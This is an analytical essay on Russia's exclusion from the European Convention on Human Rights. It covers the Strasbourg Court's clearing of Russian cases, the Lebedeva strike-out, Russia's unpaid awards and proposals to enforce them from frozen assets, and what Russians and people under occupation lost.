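The Court can decide some complaints more easily than others without Russia's cooperation. On 22 January 2026 it ruled in favour of several people whom Russia had punished for political criticism or peaceful activism, including an anarchist from Arkhangelsk and a group of elders from Ingushetia. The human-rights organisation Memorial explains in *The Cases of Lavrov, Khalimov, and the Council of Teips* that Russian courts had relied on vaguely worded laws in all these cases. The applicants could presumably supply the rulings against them, and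 the laws were public, so the judges needed little evidence from Russia. A prisoner who says that guards beat him depends much more on custody logs and medical records that the state holds. The Commission had the same difficulty in the second Greek case.

A government's silence can, however, end a case that it brought itself. The Court struck out Russia's case against Ukraine because it took Russia's lack of communication to mean that Russia no longer wanted to pursue the case, according to The Kyiv Independent's *European Court of Human Rights strikes down Russia's claims against Ukraine*.

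Russia has lost almost every case that reached judgment. The European Court of Human Rights found at least one violation in 216 of its 217 Russian judgments in 2023, according to an earlier profile by the Court, and in 153 of 156 in 2025. The lack of a defence may have contributed, but we cannot tell from these figures by how much, because the Court filters out weak complaints before judgment. In 2025 it rejected or struck out 1,017 applications against Russia and decided 1,822 by judgment.

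### Clearing the backlog

The Insider, which reviewed the Court's 2026 decision, reports the following figures for Russian applications unrelated to armed conflicts.

| | Applications |
| --- | --- |
| Pending in September 2022 | about 15,800 |
| New applications since then | plus 2,100 |
| Decided by judgment | minus 14,500 |
| Rejected or struck out | minus 2,500 |
| Remaining | about 900 |

People kept filing new applications because some had to wait for the Russian courts to finish with their cases. According to Meduza's *Europe’s human rights court drops 879 Russian complaints*, the most recent complaint that the Court dropped dated from September 2024, two years after the Convention stopped binding Russia.

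The Court did most of this work in 2023 and 2024. Its judgments in Russian cases of every kind covered 4,466 applications in 2023, 6,736 in 2024, 1,822 in 2025 and 313 in 2026 up to July.

The European Court of Human Rights achieved this pace by grouping similar complaints. The average Russian judgment in 2023 covered about 20 applications, and one case dealt with 161 applications from media organisations and individuals. Maxim Olenichev, a lawyer with six complaints among those the Court later dropped, told Meduza that it grouped cases by the most sensitive issues. These included the persecution of politicians and activists, and the laws under which Russia labels people "foreign agents" and organisations "extremist" or "undesirable". In many of the recent rulings, which were no more than 15 paragraphs long, the Court found a violation of a particular right and sometimes awarded compensation.

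A commentary published by OMCT, the World Organisation Against Torture, objected to the speed. It argued that the Court was contradicting its own practice in similar cases to clear the backlog, and that Russians' rights had come to matter less than other people's. But if the Court hadn't grouped the cases, most of the 14,500 applicants would probably still have been waiting when it stopped deciding them in 2026.

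### The last 879 applications

On 3 September 2026 the Court published *Lebedeva and Others v. Russia*, a decision it had adopted unanimously on 7 July. The Court struck out all 879 remaining applications that did not concern the conflicts in Ukraine and Georgia. More than 1,500 people and organisations had brought them, the earliest in 2007.

Three of the cases involved the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024. In one, he argued that Russia had convicted him a second time in 2017 to keep him out of the 2018 presidential election. A separate case, brought by 297 applicants, concerned the 2004 siege of a school in Beslan, in which more than 330 people died. The applicants complained that Russia had not complied with the Court's earlier judgment about the attack. The list also included cases brought by Jehovah's Witnesses whom Russia had designated as extremists, and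 by relatives of people who died on the Kolskaya drilling platform in 2011.

The exception for armed conflicts did not cover Chechnya. According to Memorial's *We Are Outraged by the ECHR’s Decision to Strike Out 879 Applications* (2026), victims of bombings in the second Chechen war were among those whose applications the Court struck out.

Article 37 of the Convention allows the Court to strike out an application if, for any reason it establishes, continuing to examine it is "no longer justified". The Court did not need to find the complaints weak, and it acknowledged that they contained potentially well-founded allegations, as Amnesty International's *Russia* (2026) points out.

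The Court cited Russia's complete refusal to co-operate, but said that neither this nor the poor prospect of enforcement was its only reason. It had already ruled on the main types of violation in Russia, and the remaining cases did "not appear to raise issues of marked importance", in a phrase quoted by the Free Russia Foundation. Continuing with them would also have diverted substantial resources from complaints against the organisation's 46 members.

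The Court can restore the applications if circumstances change, for example if Russia rejoins the Convention and starts co-operating again. It set no date for reconsidering them, so the applicants' claims remain undecided.

### Whether the Court should have continued

Amnesty called on the Court to reverse the decision and on member governments to give the Court enough money and staff. It argued that Russia's defiance, a shortage of resources or the lack of new legal questions could not justify turning victims away. Memorial called the decision one of the most shameful in the Court's history and argued that saving resources cannot by itself outweigh the Court's duty to continue with a case where respect for human rights requires it.

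The Court seems to answer that it had already established Russia's responsibility for the main kinds of violation. Those findings help a historian or a future Russian reformer more than an applicant, whose complaint is about what happened to one person. But the applicants were competing for the judges' time with people in 46 other countries, many of whose governments do carry out judgments. The extra funding Amnesty requested would ease that competition, but the Court does not set its own budget.

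How much work the Court saved is hard to judge. In 2025 alone, it decided twice as many Russian applications by judgment as it dropped in *Lebedeva*. But Olenichev said that the last 879 fitted none of the groups, so the Court believed it would have to review each individually. He thought it could still have issued short rulings at little cost. He suspected that the main reason for dropping them was money, because Russia no longer contributes to the budget and other governments could ask why the Court was spending their money on Russian cases.

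The lawyers who spoke to Meduza disagreed about how much the applicants had lost. Vadim Prokhorov, who represented the former member of parliament Gennady Gudkov, said compensation was usually very small and that the Court's legal position was what mattered. Olenichev said a finding of a violation could support an application for asylum or a humanitarian visa, and that interest would build up on an unpaid award for decades. A third lawyer, who works in Russia and spoke anonymously, had never seen such a ruling decide an asylum case. The lawyer accepted that the rulings changed little in practice, but was deeply disappointed that the Court would not even declare that Russia had violated people's rights.

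The anonymous lawyer also pointed out that Russia ignores judgments about the war in Ukraine, so if defiance made a case pointless, the Court should have dropped the conflict cases too. This objection is weakened by the fact that defiance was only one of the Court's reasons. The conflict cases raise larger legal questions, and victims in Ukraine have a better chance of receiving money from Russian assets abroad.

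In *The ECHR Has Abandoned Russians Who Are Victims of Their Own Government*, Vaipan and a colleague (2026) called the decision unprecedented in international justice. But the Court had struck out far more applications in 2017, in *Burmych and Others v. Ukraine*, which disposed of 12,148 complaints that Ukraine had failed to carry out its own courts' rulings. The Court passed those complaints to the Committee of Ministers, which was already supervising a judgment on the same problem, and Ukraine was a member state that still took part in the process. The applicants in *Lebedeva* had no such alternative in Strasbourg. The anonymous lawyer said they could now turn only to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, and that some had already missed its deadline.

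The decision also sets an awkward precedent, because a government that leaves and then refuses to answer can now expect the Court to drop some of the complaints against it, provided that they are numerous and legally familiar. Russia probably did not stay silent for this reason, since it had decided to ignore the judgments anyway. But a government that still cared about its record might stay silent to get complaints dropped.

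### The conflict cases that continue

Roughly 5,700 individual applications about armed conflicts remain. About 150 concern Russia's 2008 war with Georgia, and most of the others concern Crimea, the fighting in eastern Ukraine, events in the Sea of Azov or the full-scale invasion. The Court is also still dealing with four inter-state cases brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Opening the Door to Collective Enforcement* (2026).

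Russia's absence matters less for the evidence in inter-state cases, because a government can gather more testimony and documents than most individuals could. The Court ruled on Crimea in June 2024. On 9 July 2025 the Grand Chamber gave judgment in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, which combined three applications about the conflict in eastern Ukraine since 2014 and the invasion of 2022 with the Dutch application about Flight MH17.

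The Grand Chamber found a pattern of violations in Ukraine that included summary executions of civilians, systematic rape, forced labour and a co-ordinated state policy of torture. It considered the nature and scale of these violations unprecedented in the Council of Europe's history. It also held Russia responsible for violating the right to life, the ban on inhuman treatment and the right to an effective remedy in connection with the downing of MH17.

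The judges agreed unanimously that they had jurisdiction over events before 16 September 2022, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia found guilty by ECHR in major Ukraine-Netherlands case*. The war continued after that date, so the Court could examine less than seven months of the full-scale invasion.

The Grand Chamber postponed its decision on compensation and split the MH17 case from the other three so that it could deal with the claims separately. It said any award to Ukraine would have to take account of the Register of Damage, a list of claims for losses in the war, and of the plans for an international body to decide those claims. Otherwise a person might receive compensation twice for the same loss.

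### Russia's refusal to pay

On 11 June 2022 a law took effect in Russia under which the authorities would not enforce any judgment that became final after 15 March 2022, and nobody could use such a judgment to reopen a case in a Russian court. According to Vaughan's September 2026 report to the Assembly, *How to ensure the implementation of judgments*, the authorities could pay compensation under earlier judgments until 1 January 2023, but only in roubles and into bank accounts in Russia. Like the constitutional amendments of 2020, the law did not change Russia's duties under the Convention.

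Vaughan, a British member of the Assembly, describes Russia's earlier record on payment as mixed. Russia generally paid what the Court awarded, but not to Yukos or to victims in places such as South Ossetia and Transnistria, breakaway regions of Georgia and Moldova. It almost never made the wider changes in law or practice that would have prevented further violations. At the end of 2025, Russia still had 3,025 judgments to carry out, more than 43% of the total for all countries.

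Russia now owes about €3.4 billion, including interest. Most of that is due in a single case.

| Source of the debt | Amount due |
| --- | --- |
| Yukos | €2,712 million |
| Other individual applications | €257 million |
| Three inter-state cases brought by Georgia | €424 million |
| Total | €3,393 million |

The awards outside the Yukos case are much smaller but affect far more people. EJIL: Talk! reports more than 50,000 victims under more than 1,700 final judgments. About 30,000 are Georgians covered by the three inter-state cases, 18,000 are Russian applicants and 2,000 are Moldovans with complaints about Transnistria. If the €257 million were divided equally among the Russians and Moldovans, each would receive about €13,000.

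These debts are growing with interest. In 2019 the Court awarded Georgia €10 million for at least 1,500 Georgian citizens whom Russia had expelled in 2006, many of whom it had also detained. Russia now owes €13.5 million in that case. The totals exclude any awards over the war in Ukraine, which the Assembly thinks could reach hundreds of billions of euros.

The Committee of Ministers has continued to supervise the judgments, though Russia has not replied. It set up a public register of unpaid awards, sought information from Russian civil-society groups and worked more closely with United Nations bodies. In 2023 it moved every Russian case to its stricter supervision procedure, and in 2024 it asked the Secretary General to write to the Russian foreign minister once a year. By December 2025 it had seen no sign that Russia had taken any step since 2022 to carry out the judgments. Vaughan supports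 this work because it keeps the judgments on record, but does not expect it to produce results in the short or medium term.

### Collecting the money in foreign courts

On 30 September 2026 the Assembly adopted a resolution and a recommendation on making Russia pay. It proposed letting victims enforce their awards in the courts of other countries and creating a fund from Russian state assets. Grigory Vaypan, a lawyer at Memorial who also co-wrote the article criticising *Lebedeva*, argues in EJIL: Talk! that these were the first Council of Europe texts to support concrete ways of enforcing awards against an unwilling state.

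Russia's total debt under the Court's judgments is little more than 1% of the Russian central bank assets that Western countries froze after the invasion. Those assets are worth about €260 billion. Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors, has about €190 billion of them.

A victim who asked a court in another country to seize Russian state property would first have to overcome state immunity. This principle of international law prevents one state's courts from judging another state, and separately gives a state's property even stronger protection from seizure. Some lawyers believe that Russia waived its immunity when it agreed to be bound by the Court's judgments. States can waive immunity under international law, but it is uncertain whether a state that accepts a court's jurisdiction also agrees to let other countries seize its property to enforce that court's rulings.

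A second difficulty is that Article 46 of the Convention has the Committee of Ministers supervise judgments and does not mention enforcement by foreign courts. Vaughan argues that the article does not rule out such enforcement, since its drafters assumed that states would co-operate and did not foresee a former member that refused. He accepts that the point needs further study.

He knows of only one attempt. Three Russians living in Lithuania asked the country's Court of Appeal to recognise and enforce their Strasbourg judgments. In February 2024 a single judge dismissed the request in a brief ruling, holding that Lithuanian procedural law gave the courts no power to enforce a Strasbourg judgment against another state. The judge added that supervision belonged to the Committee of Ministers. The ruling was based largely on Lithuania's procedural code, so courts elsewhere could decide differently,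 and parliaments could change the law.

Vaughan therefore proposed a study of which member states already allow enforcement and what the others would have to change, and wanted the Committee of Ministers to consider recommending those changes. Even in a country with favourable laws, the victims would have to pay for a risky lawsuit and find Russian property that a court could seize, perhaps 20 years after the events. Many are poor and live far from the countries where most of the assets are. The owners of Yukos could afford this, but a former prisoner awarded a few thousand euros probably could not.

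### A fund from Russian assets

Under the Assembly's other proposal, governments would transfer Russian state assets to a fund linked to the Council of Europe. The fund would pay the victims, who would not have to sue anyone. It could be a trust, an account that the organisation holds until certain conditions are met, or a separate arrangement among willing states. Russia's debt would fall by whatever the fund paid out.

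Some lawyers argue that immunity restricts only courts, so a government could transfer the assets by its own decision. Others rely on the doctrine of countermeasures, which allows a state to do something normally unlawful to make another state stop breaking international law and repair the damage. A countermeasure must be proportionate, temporary and reversible.

Vaughan believes using the assets for awards to Ukraine would meet these conditions. The awards could not exceed the damage Russia had caused, and the transfer would be temporary because it would last only until Russia paid. Calling the transfer reversible is rather strained, since a fund could hardly recover money from victims it had already paid. Vaughan answers that Russia would get credit for the payments, and that the rules on countermeasures require reversibility only as far as possible.

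An expert panel of the International Institute for Strategic Studies considered such a use of the assets lawful, while the Dutch government's advisory committee on international law thought it would be open to challenge. If a court later ruled against the transfer, the government that made it might have to repay Russia. But Russia would struggle to bring a case at the International Court of Justice because it does not accept that court's compulsory jurisdiction.

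Governments also worry that other countries would move their reserves elsewhere if Europe took Russia's. The G7 countries agreed to give Ukraine the profits from the frozen assets but not the assets themselves. The European Union borrowed €90 billion on the markets to help finance Ukraine in 2026 and 2027. Vaughan hopes that governments would be less reluctant if an international court had ordered the payment, since investors could see that the seizure enforced a judgment. That may be true, but Ukraine also needs the same assets for its defence and reconstruction, and paying the Court's awards from them would leave less for both.

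For these reasons, Vaughan's draft limited the fund to inter-state cases brought by Ukraine. He thought the Committee of Ministers was unlikely to pursue a proposal that used frozen assets for every judgment against Russia. The Assembly amended his text to cover all of the Court's awards against Russia, but it still wanted the central bank's assets set aside for future awards to Ukraine.

The amendment includes the 18,000 Russian applicants in the scheme, but there is no obvious source of money for them. They might have to rely on property owned by Russian state companies. Vaughan warns that such assets are hard to locate and value, and that commercial creditors may also claim them. The fund also depends on the Committee of Ministers accepting the recommendation.

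If governments create the fund, it could pay only people to whom the Court had awarded compensation. The applicants in the 879 cases covered by the *Lebedeva* decision would therefore receive nothing unless the Court restored their complaints and ruled on them. Prokhorov is convinced that Russian victims will eventually receive money from frozen assets. He thinks the Court will have to return to the cases sooner or later and would have done better to hear them now.

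## Measuring what people lost

Greeks lost little direct protection when the Convention stopped binding their country in June 1970. Because Greece had accepted neither individual applications nor the Court's jurisdiction, its people had depended on other governments to bring cases. After June 1970, those governments could no longer complain about anything new done by the junta, which stayed in power for another four years. Even after democracy returned, Greece did not let individuals apply until 1985.

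Russians lost a right they were using every day. In September 2022 Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General of the Council of Europe, said Russia's departure from the Convention would "deprive more than 140 million Russian citizens" of its protection. Human Rights House Foundation's *Addressing Russia’s human rights crisis following its exclusion* called the exclusion a tragedy for Russian citizens, although the foundation had no doubt that Russia had broken the membership conditions.

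The figure of 140 million is roughly Russia's population. It measures the loss only if Russians could use the Court, its judgments changed something, this would have continued during the war, and nothing has replaced the Court.

### Access to the Court

Anyone in Russia could apply to the European Court of Human Rights free of charge. In 2021, Russia's last full year as a member, the Court assigned 9,064 new applications against Russia to judges, about one for every 16,000 inhabitants. Of the 6,002 applications that it decided that year, it rejected or struck out 5,261 and delivered judgment on 741.

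Applicants whose cases reached a judgment nearly always won. According to yearly figures compiled by Kahn, the Court found at least one violation in 2,943 judgments concerning Russia between 2001 and 2021, and none in 117.

The table combines Kahn's figures with the compensation the Court awarded, taken from the Council of Europe's *Country Factsheet* (2021) and *15th Annual Report of the Committee of Ministers 2021*. Russia's Audit Chamber counted the payments, as reported in Semnasem's *Russian officials spent more than a billion rubles on legal settlements* (2020).

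| Year | Judgments finding a violation | Russian share of the Court's pending applications | Compensation awarded | Paid by Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 222 | 9.8% | €7.4 million | 500 million roubles |
| 2017 | 293 | 13.8% | €14.6 million | 900 million roubles |
| 2018 | 238 | 20.9% | €13.1 million | 780 million roubles |
| 2019 | 186 | 25.0% | €28.6 million | 1,136 million roubles |
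| 2020 | 173 | 22.0% | €11.5 million | – |
| 2021 | 219 | 24.2% | €11.9 million | – |

People therefore had real access to the Court, but only a few thousand a year used it and several hundred won. For everyone else the Court was more like insurance, which has some value even to people who never make a claim. How much value depends on what a successful claimant receives.

### Money

Russia usually paid compensation, though often late. Zamboni (2021) reached this conclusion in *Implementation of the Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights*, written for the European Implementation Network, which presses governments to carry out judgments. In 2021 the Committee of Ministers recorded 293 payments by Russia, 193 of them after the deadline. At the end of the year it was still waiting for confirmation of payment in 730 cases, and in 539 of these the deadline had passed more than six months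 earlier. These figures count missing confirmations, so some of the applicants may already have been paid.

The totals are uncertain. *Russia Ordered to Pay $1M to Police Brutality Victims* (The Moscow Times, 2020) cites Russian officials as saying that the country had paid just over 600 million roubles in 2019 and €200 million over 20 years. The 2019 figure is little more than half of what the auditors found. In three of the rulings the article covers, the Court awarded 29 people €835,000, or nearly €29,000 each, which is a large sum for most Russians.

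The main exceptions were Yukos and cases that touched on Russia's power abroad. *Promo-LEX*, a Moldova Live article on the work of a Moldovan rights group, reports that Russia paid the applicants in two cases about Transnistria, *Ilaşcu* and *Pisari*, but refused in all the others. Shortly before the expulsion, the Committee of Ministers adopted a decision, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, regretting that Russia had still given no date for paying the €10 million it owed Georgia.

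If Russia had remained a member during the war, it would probably have kept paying compensation to most of its own citizens who won judgments against it. The sums were small for a state, and Russian rights groups told Zamboni that officials regarded a judgment as carried out once they had paid. Officials also paid opponents. Meduza's *Russia agrees to pay Alexey Navalny compensation for his detention* (2021) reported that in February 2021, less than two weeks after a Moscow court jailed Alexei Navalny, the Justice Ministry accepted a ruling that he should receive compensation for an earlier detention. Ukrainian victims of the invasion would have had little reason to expect payment, since Georgians were still waiting for money over events in 2006.

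### Release and retrial

Under Russia's Code of Criminal Procedure, a defendant could have a case reopened if the Strasbourg Court found that the trial had violated the Convention. Navalny and the businessman Pyotr Ofitserov had their case reopened this way in 2016. The Supreme Court of the Russian Federation's *Postanovlenie prezidiuma verkhovnogo suda ob otmene prigovora po delu Kirovlesa*, the decision quashing their embezzlement convictions, cites the Strasbourg judgment as the reason. A Russian court convicted both men again the following year.

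Alexei Pichugin is a former Yukos security official serving a life sentence. Russia paid him compensation and reopened his case, but its courts upheld his convictions without fully re-examining the evidence in light of the Strasbourg court's findings, according to a Committee text on Lexploria.

The Court could do more for people whose cases did not matter to the government. Zamboni describes the case of Khanamirova, a mother whose husband forced her out of their home without her five-month-old son. She won custody in a Russian court, but the authorities failed to enforce the order for more than four years. The Strasbourg Court ruled in her favour in June 2011, and by the following April she had her son back. Other mothers have since won similar judgments but still cannot see their children.

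Membership would probably have preserved retrials in ordinary criminal cases, which a Russian law of June 2022 ended for the Court's judgments that became final after 15 March. It would have done little for political prisoners. In the same month that Russia agreed to compensate Navalny, the Court ordered it to release him. Russia was then a full member with its voting rights restored, but it refused. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe does not give in* noted that Navalny was still in prison two years later.

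### Legal reform

A change in the law can help people who have never heard of the Court. The Council of Europe's *Execution of the European Court of Human Rights’ Judgments* lists 63 human-rights problems in Russia on which the Committee of Ministers had closed its supervision before the expulsion. There was less reform than this total suggests, because the list includes a lost case file, a prisoner deprived of his glasses and the presence of medical students at a birth. But some of the other changes affected many people.

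Between 2008 and 2013, new legislation and rulings by Russia's highest courts required judges who ordered detention before trial to give reasons and set a time limit, and to hear the accused and a lawyer first. Another reform made civil judgments more secure. Under a Soviet-era procedure called *nadzor*, or supervisory review, higher courts could reopen a judgment long after it had become final. Russia imposed strict time limits on such reviews, and from 2012 only the Presidium of the Supreme Court could open one.

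The longest-running effort began in 2002 with the first judgment against Russia. Anatoly Burdov, who had worked on the clean-up after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, had won several Russian court orders for money that the state did not pay. He returned to Strasbourg with the same complaint and won again in 2009. Kahn treats Burdov's return as a sign that Russia was going backwards, but the second judgment led to a new legal remedy for people whom the state owed money under a court order, and the Committee closed the matter in 2016.

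Even a judgment that Russia officially resisted could have some effect. In 2016 its Constitutional Court limited compliance with the European Court's ruling on prisoners' right to vote, because the Russian constitution bars prisoners from voting. Parliament then introduced a new punishment, community work in correctional centres, that let offenders keep the vote. The Committee of Ministers accepted this and closed the case in 2019, although people in ordinary prisons still could not vote.

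Most of the larger problems remained. When Zamboni examined the record in late 2020, Russia had yet to fully implement 91% of the previous ten years' leading judgments, which are those that identify a new, usually systemic, problem. The Council of Europe warns that a state hasn't necessarily ignored a pending case, since it has often paid the applicant and may be partway through a reform. But in nearly six out of ten leading cases, Russia was late in submitting even a plan or a progress report.

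Several important groups of judgments were still waiting in March 2021:

- **Chechnya:** killings, torture and disappearances, mostly between 1999 and 2006, with no effective investigation. The first judgments became final in 2005.
- **Police torture:** officers abusing suspects to extract confessions. The first judgment became final in 2006.
- **Remand prisons:** poor conditions and inadequate medical care. The first judgment became final in 2002.
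- **Protest:** arbitrary restrictions on public events, including repeated bans on gay pride marches. The two leading judgments became final in 2011 and 2017.

In 2018 the Russian Supreme Court instructed lower courts to interpret the rules on protest in line with the Convention, but the rights groups that monitored the case said the authorities ignored this instruction. Russia also had no specific law against domestic violence, despite a 2019 judgment in favour of Valeriya Volodina, whose former partner had assaulted, kidnapped and stalked her. In general, Russia was more willing to fix its court procedures than to restrain the police and security services or allow street protests.

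War would have made those harder reforms even less likely. The earlier reforms did not lapse on the cut-off date, because Russia had written many of them into its own codes, but Russians can no longer complain to Strasbourg if officials ignore them. Russian judges also have less reason to consult the Court's case law. The Moscow Times reported that when the Supreme Court voided its 2013 decree on applying the Convention, it also removed references to the Strasbourg judgments from other legal acts.

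### An official record

A judgment also creates a record of what a state did to a person that is hard to dismiss. In *Carter v. Russia*, the Court held in 2021 that Russia was responsible for poisoning the former security officer Alexander Litvinenko in London. Russia did not supply the documents the judges had requested, so even as a member it did not reliably provide evidence.

Memorial argues that official recognition gives victims moral support and preserves a record for future democratic reform. Clare Ovey, the Council of Europe official responsible for the execution of judgments, similarly told Agence Europe that decisions taken now could be "useful" later.

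Of the four benefits, the record of what Russia did depended least on Russia's goodwill, and it would almost certainly have survived if Russia had remained a member. The Court showed this by continuing to decide cases without Russia's participation, at least until it struck out the last 879 applications unrelated to armed conflict. But the record covers only events up to 16 September 2022. Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024, so the Court cannot rule on whether the state was responsible.

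### The part that was due to the expulsion

Even without the expulsion, Russia's own notice of withdrawal would have ended its membership, and its Convention duties with it, on 31 December 2022. The expulsion therefore took away at most 106 days of protection, counted from the actual cut-off date, and none if the Russian letter was also a valid denunciation of the Convention.

The Council of Europe's leaders blamed Moscow, rather than their own decision, for depriving Russians of protection. On 15 March they said that "through their actions in Ukraine the Russian authorities deprive the Russian people" of the Convention's benefits (Euronews, 2022).

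Critics of the expulsion could reply that Russia gave notice only because the Committee was about to act. The more useful comparison is with a Russia that stayed on as a suspended member. But Russia was very unlikely to stay, because it had announced on 10 March that it would stop taking part. Even if it had stayed, the Court would have had little power over wartime repression. Russia was still a member in December 2021, when its Supreme Court ordered the closure of Memorial, and on 4 March 2022, when the country made spreading "false information" about its armed forces a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison.

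A Russian who remained under the Court's jurisdiction would probably have kept the prospect of modest compensation, a retrial if the case was not political, and a ruling on what had happened. This is far less than the word "protection" suggests, and it would have reached only thousands of people a year in a country of 140 million. For many of them, though, no Russian institution offered as much. A man beaten by the police could rarely get a prosecutor to investigate, but he could get a judgment from Strasbourg and a sum equal to several years' wages.

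### People outside Russia's borders

The figure of 140 million also leaves people out. The Convention protected everyone under Russia's jurisdiction, including several million in occupied parts of Ukraine who are not Russian citizens or have had to take Russian passports. They had no say in Russia's conduct or departure.

By July 2025, Ukrainians had about 7,000 applications against Russia pending before the Court, according to Ukrinform's *Nearly 7,000 applications made to the ECHR by Ukrainians over Russian actions*. Margarita Sokorenko, who represents Ukraine at the Court, said the Court would not consider applications lodged after 16 September 2022. The limit depends on when the events happened, not when the application was lodged, but she was right that the Court would not consider applications against Russia over harm suffered since then.

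Bringing a case against Ukraine instead is not much help, because Ukraine does not control the territory. The Court considered a similar situation in *Mozer v. the Republic of Moldova and Russia* (2016), which concerned a man detained by the separatist authorities in Transnistria. It held that he was within the jurisdiction of both countries, but that only Russia had violated his rights. A person detained there today can still bring a case against Moldova, but not against Russia, the state that the Court held responsible in *Mozer*.

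If Russia had remained a party to the Convention, people under occupation would have gained mainly a continuing record of violations, covering the years of occupation after September 2022. They could not have relied on Russia to release or compensate them, but a finding by the Court could have supported a later claim on Russian assets.

Ukrainians have some alternatives that Russians lack. The Register of Damage accepts claims for harm in Ukraine since 24 February 2022, including harm after the Convention's cut-off date. The International Criminal Court can prosecute individuals for war crimes and crimes against humanity committed in Ukraine. Neither body decides whether Russia violated a particular person's human rights.

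### What remains at the United Nations

The closest substitute for the Court is the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 independent experts that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Russia is bound by the Covenant and has accepted individual complaints since 1991, when it was still part of the Soviet Union. The Covenant protects largely the same rights as the Convention, including freedom from torture, fair trial, free expression and peaceful assembly. It also applies where a state exercises power abroad, so Ukrainians under occupation can use it.

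The Human Rights Committee issues "views", which do not bind a state as a judgment does. It can call for compensation or release, but it does not normally set an amount, and no equivalent of the Committee of Ministers presses for payment. Its part-time members decide at most a few hundred complaints a year from more than 100 countries, whereas in 2021 the Court decided 741 applications by judgment against Russia alone. The Human Rights Committee can therefore replace some of the official record for a small number of people, but it is a poor substitute for the compensation the Court awarded.

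The UN Human Rights Council, a separate body made up of governments, created the post of special rapporteur on human rights in Russia in October 2022, three weeks after the cut-off date. Seventeen governments voted for it, six voted against and 24 abstained. Mariana Katzarova, a Bulgarian human-rights expert, took up the post in May 2023, and the UN council renewed the mandate in the autumns of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Russia does not recognise the mandate or let Katzarova into the country.

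Katzarova can publish reports and write to the Russian government about individual cases, which the Court never did on its own initiative. She can describe a whole system of repression without waiting for a victim to exhaust all remedies in the Russian courts. But she cannot issue binding rulings, and governments must vote regularly to renew her post.

### The remaining Council of Europe treaties

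Russia stayed in the Council of Europe treaties that are open to non-members, which preserved some outside supervision for a time. The most important was the European Convention for the Prevention of Torture, under which the anti-torture committee visits places of detention. These visits could protect prisoners who were too frightened to complain, because nobody had to file an application first.

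In September 2025, President Putin signed a law to leave this treaty. Leaving requires twelve months' notice, so Russia's duties should have ended around the autumn of 2026. Russia has never joined the UN treaty that provides for similar visits. It had already left the Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities in 2024. After the expulsion, it also remained a party to treaties on subjects such as data protection and the sexual abuse of children, but none of these lets a prisoner or a protester bring a case before an international court.

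Russia gave up the visits and the protection of minorities by its own decisions, well after the Committee had expelled it. Expulsion probably made those decisions easier, since Russia no longer had a place in the organisation to defend. In March 2022, supporters of expulsion could point to the remaining treaties as a partial safeguard, but little of it was left by late 2026.

### The death penalty

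Many people feared that Russia would bring back executions, as Medvedev had suggested the day after the suspension. No judicial execution has been reported in Russia since it left, even though prominent politicians called for the death penalty after gunmen killed more than 140 people at the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow in March 2024.

Russia stopped carrying out executions in 1996, the year it joined the Council of Europe, but never ratified the protocol to the Convention that abolishes the death penalty in peacetime. The ban rests on rulings by Russia's Constitutional Court in 1999 and 2009. Membership helped bring about the ban, and the 2009 ruling relied partly on commitments Russia made when it joined. Because the ban was part of Russian law, it did not end automatically when Russia left. The government could still seek to reverse it, and Russians would then have no appeal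 to Strasbourg.

The ban on the death penalty did not extend in practice to occupied Ukraine. In June 2022 a court run by Russian-backed separatists in Donetsk sentenced to death two British men and a Moroccan who had all served in the Ukrainian forces. The Strasbourg Court, which still had jurisdiction over Russia, ordered it to prevent the executions. Russia released the three men in a prisoner exchange that September, though it is unclear whether the Court's order influenced their release. A prisoner facing the same sentence now could not ask the Court for such an order against Russia.

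## Measuring what the organisation gained

Supporters of expelling Russia accepted that its people would lose something, but thought the Council of Europe would lose its integrity if Russia stayed. Testing that claim requires a definition of integrity. Here, an organisation has integrity if it applies its own membership conditions, if a member that violates them cannot distort its decisions, and if the other members take its rules seriously. Votes, budgets and court statistics provide some evidence on each point, but it is much harder to show that removing one government made the others behave better.

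### The case for removing Russia

The European Stability Initiative (ESI), a Berlin think tank, had campaigned against concessions to Russia since 2018. Its paper *Why Russia had to be expelled from the Council of Europe* starts from the Council's purpose of helping democracies remain democracies. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, a French resistance fighter who helped to inspire the Convention, had warned that freedoms disappear one by one, so somebody must sound the alarm early. ESI points out that such a system assumes each government wants to hear the alarm, and that a government that does not can use its membership to weaken the system for everyone.

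ESI thought this had already happened by 2019, when the Assembly changed its rules to readmit the Russian delegation. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia, and Andrius Kubilius, twice prime minister of Lithuania, had signed a letter warning the Assembly not to give in. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, later told the Secretary General that Russia's unconditional return had caused a crisis of confidence. The German law professor Thomas Giegerich (2022) considered the expulsion inevitable because Russia had moved from abandoning the organisation's values to actively undermining them.

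ESI also answered people who worried about Russians losing access to the Court. By its count, Russia had implemented only 1,259 of 3,056 judgments, or 41%, the worst record of any member except Azerbaijan. Of the 82 cases the Committee of Ministers treated as priorities, 61 had still not been implemented. Alexei Navalny had won all seven of his cases by April 2021, and Russia had paid him compensation but had neither quashed his convictions nor stopped harassing him. Ten months before the invasion of Ukraine, ESI wanted the Committee to make Russia choose between releasing Navalny and being suspended.

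In ESI's view, access to the Court was worth little if Russia could ignore the most important rulings. That undervalues the compensation and retrials that ordinary applicants received. But the argument about integrity does not depend on the Court being useless to Russians, because a member that chooses which judgments to obey shows other members that they can do the same.

### What the Greek case did for the Convention

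Historians and lawyers have had longer to judge the effects of the Greek case, and many think it raised the standing of the whole system. The legal historian Ed Bates calls it one of the most famous cases in the Convention's history. It was the first in which the Commission formally found a violation, and newspapers followed it for nearly two years. Bates and the legal scholar Mikael Rask Madsen credit it with strengthening the system by isolating a state responsible for serious abuses. The law scholar Shai Dothan argues that Greece's reputation on human rights was so poor that its exit did no damage. The historian Effie Pedaliu argues that the case helped break down the idea that human rights were a country's internal affair.

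Some effects of the Greek case are easy to trace. The Commission's definition of torture influenced the UN's 1975 declaration and 1984 convention against torture. The case also contributed to the 1987 European Convention for the Prevention of Torture.

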